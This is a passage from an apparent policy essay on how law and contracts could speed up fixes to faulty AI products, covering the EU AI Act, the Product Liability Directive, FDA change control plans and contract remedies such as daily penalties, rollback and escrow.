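Nobody can rely on these high-risk duties yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore have a reason to add a filter to an old system instead of doing the redesign that would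 fix it.

Separate rules have applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Their vendors must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty does cover hosted models, but again sets no deadline for the fix.

### When a repairer becomes the provider

Under the AI Act, outside repairers risk becoming the legal provider of a high-risk system if they substantially modify it. Suppose an employer hires a repairer to retrain a recruitment tool that unfairly rejects older applicants. If the retraining changes the tool enough to require a new assessment, the company that did the retraining takes over the provider's duties. It has to assess and document the system, monitor it and report serious incidents, and it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies,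 whichever is lower).

A small repair firm might refuse the job for that reason. The rule is sensible because somebody should test a retrained recruitment tool before employers use it on real applicants, and the original vendor can't vouch for changes it never saw. But the vendor can make the same correction with its existing documents, tests and staff, so the rule gives it another advantage over outsiders.

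The act partly makes up for this by requiring the original provider to cooperate with the new one, including by giving it information and reasonable technical access. That might help a repairer more than any US repair law would. But the repairer has to accept the legal burden first, and may not know how much help to expect.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines set a clearer threshold for general-purpose models. A company that modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A repair like Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek R1 would almost certainly fall far below that. If the repaired model is then used in a high-risk system, the stricter rules for that system still apply.

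### Who pays when the fix is late?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive could make vendors liable for more of the harm their products cause. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Each country must first put the directive into its own law. If a country is late, an injured person normally can't sue a private company under the directive itself.

The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on the vendor's servers, which makes it broader than the Cyber Resilience Act. But it excludes mere information, so a vendor might argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information and not a defective product. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

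Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect was within its control and came from a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A vendor that insists on making every fix itself therefore remains responsible when it fails to make one.

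This should encourage faster fixes, but perhaps not by much. As calculated earlier, a vendor would have to bear four times as much of the harm before it halved its time to correction. The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property or loss of personal data. A charity that had to close its chatbot couldn't claim for its own losses, and a patient with a false diagnosis in their record couldn't claim for worry alone.

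Claimants may also get help finding out what went wrong. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Disclosure comes too late to protect the first victim, but it could expose a flaw that is still harming others.

The directive has the same drawback for outside repairers as the AI Act. Someone who substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's involvement takes on the manufacturer's liability, except for harm caused by parts the change didn't affect. Ordinary repairs carry no such liability, but it may be unclear whether retraining a model counts as one. Manufacturers, in turn, fear being held liable for other people's faulty repairs, and Colorado law protects them from that.

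### Approving fixes in advance

A regulator's review of a fix to medical AI can take longer than the technical work. The FDA aims to decide on most moderate-risk devices within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for certain changes before it needs them.

The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a sepsis model could plan to retrain it whenever its accuracy drops at a hospital with unusual patients. The plan would specify which data to use, how accurate the new version must be and how to tell users about it. If the retrained model passed, the manufacturer could release it without a new application.

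These plans work only for failures somebody foresaw. A plan to retrain a sepsis model doesn't cover turning it into a test for another disease, and it may not cover an unexpected fault in how the model processes doctors' notes. Plans also matter less for simple repairs, because the FDA generally doesn't require a new application for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity or restores the device to its approved specifications.

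These plans belong to manufacturers, but the FDA could in principle approve ones that let a hospital retrain the model using the manufacturer's method. Hospitals with enough data and staff might then correct local problems without waiting for the manufacturer's engineers.

### What contracts can add

Contracts can cover hosted models now, before any new law is passed. Vendors' standard guarantees usually cover uptime, but a chatbot could meet a 99.9% uptime guarantee while inventing a diagnosis for every patient. A useful contract would define what counts as a failure and set separate deadlines for acknowledging it, mitigating it and fixing its root cause, because a vendor can meet a one-hour "response time" by sending an email.

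The type of penalty matters too, and one charged for each day of delay can speed up a fix. In the earlier example, a vendor that bore $400 of harm a day took 50 days to fix a flaw. If the contract also makes the vendor pay the customer $500 for each day of delay, the repair time that costs the vendor least falls to about 33 days. The total cost to society drops from $520,000 to about $363,000. This total leaves out the penalty, which only moves money from the vendor to the customer.

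A single penalty for missing a 30-day deadline would speed up this vendor's fix only if it exceeded about $5,300, the extra cost of finishing in 30 days instead of 50. A penalty above that amount would get the fix delivered on day 30, but it would give a vendor that had already missed the deadline no further reason to hurry. Both kinds of penalty could also encourage the vendor to rush its tests or argue that the failure isn't covered, so the contract should require the fix to keep working for some time before the payments stop for good.

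Advance notice of changes would have helped NEDA, whose chief executive said that Cass had added generated answers to the Tessa chatbot without NEDA's approval. With 30 days' notice, a deployer can test a new version before its users see it. The contract should let the vendor release urgent safety fixes without notice and explain them afterwards, so that the notice period doesn't delay them.

By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers choose a dated, unchanging version of a model, and Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In November 2025, Anthropic also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Preserved weights make a later rollback possible, but the promise doesn't oblige Anthropic to offer one.

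Staying on one model version protects customers from a bad update but also keeps that version's flaws. Customers then have to decide when to switch, which brings back the delay that hosted models were supposed to remove. A rollback term in the contract could set a time limit for returning to the previous version and require the vendor to explain any refusal.

Under an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits its code with a third party, which releases it to customers if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. For an AI product, the deposit would also need to include the model's weights, standing instructions, filters and safety tests, and customers would need suitable computers and staff who could use the deposited material. A small company that builds on another firm's hosted model can't deposit that firm's weights, so if the model itself fails, customers might not receive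 the part that needs fixing.

Customers who can bargain get better contract terms. A large hospital group might get daily penalties and detailed logs, while a small clinic accepts the standard terms. Bystanders don't sign anything, so they depend on the law or on how well a deployer negotiates.

| Instrument | Delay it shortens | Main side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access to repair tools and software | Diagnosis and delivery, mainly for machines | Poor repairs; little use for hosted models |
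| Right to add filters or train a private version | Mitigation, and root fixes for customers with enough skill | Weakened safeguards; duplicated work |
| Cyber Resilience Act reporting | Reporting to authorities | No deadline for the fix |
| AI Act duties on high-risk systems | Reporting, stopping and correcting | Outside repairers may become the legal provider |
| Product liability | Making and delivering the vendor's fix; access to evidence | Covers only some harm; may deter outside changes |
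| Predetermined change control plans | Regulatory review | Cover only changes the manufacturer foresaw |
| Daily penalties in a contract | Making and delivering the vendor's fix | Rushed tests and disputes over what counts as a failure |
| Notice of changes | Noticing and testing | Can hold up urgent fixes if there is no exception |
| Fixed versions and rollback | Mitigation after a bad update | Old flaws stay in use |
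| Detailed logs | Diagnosis | Private conversations could leak |
| Escrow | The wait for a new maintainer after a vendor closes | Useless without the weights and people who can run them |
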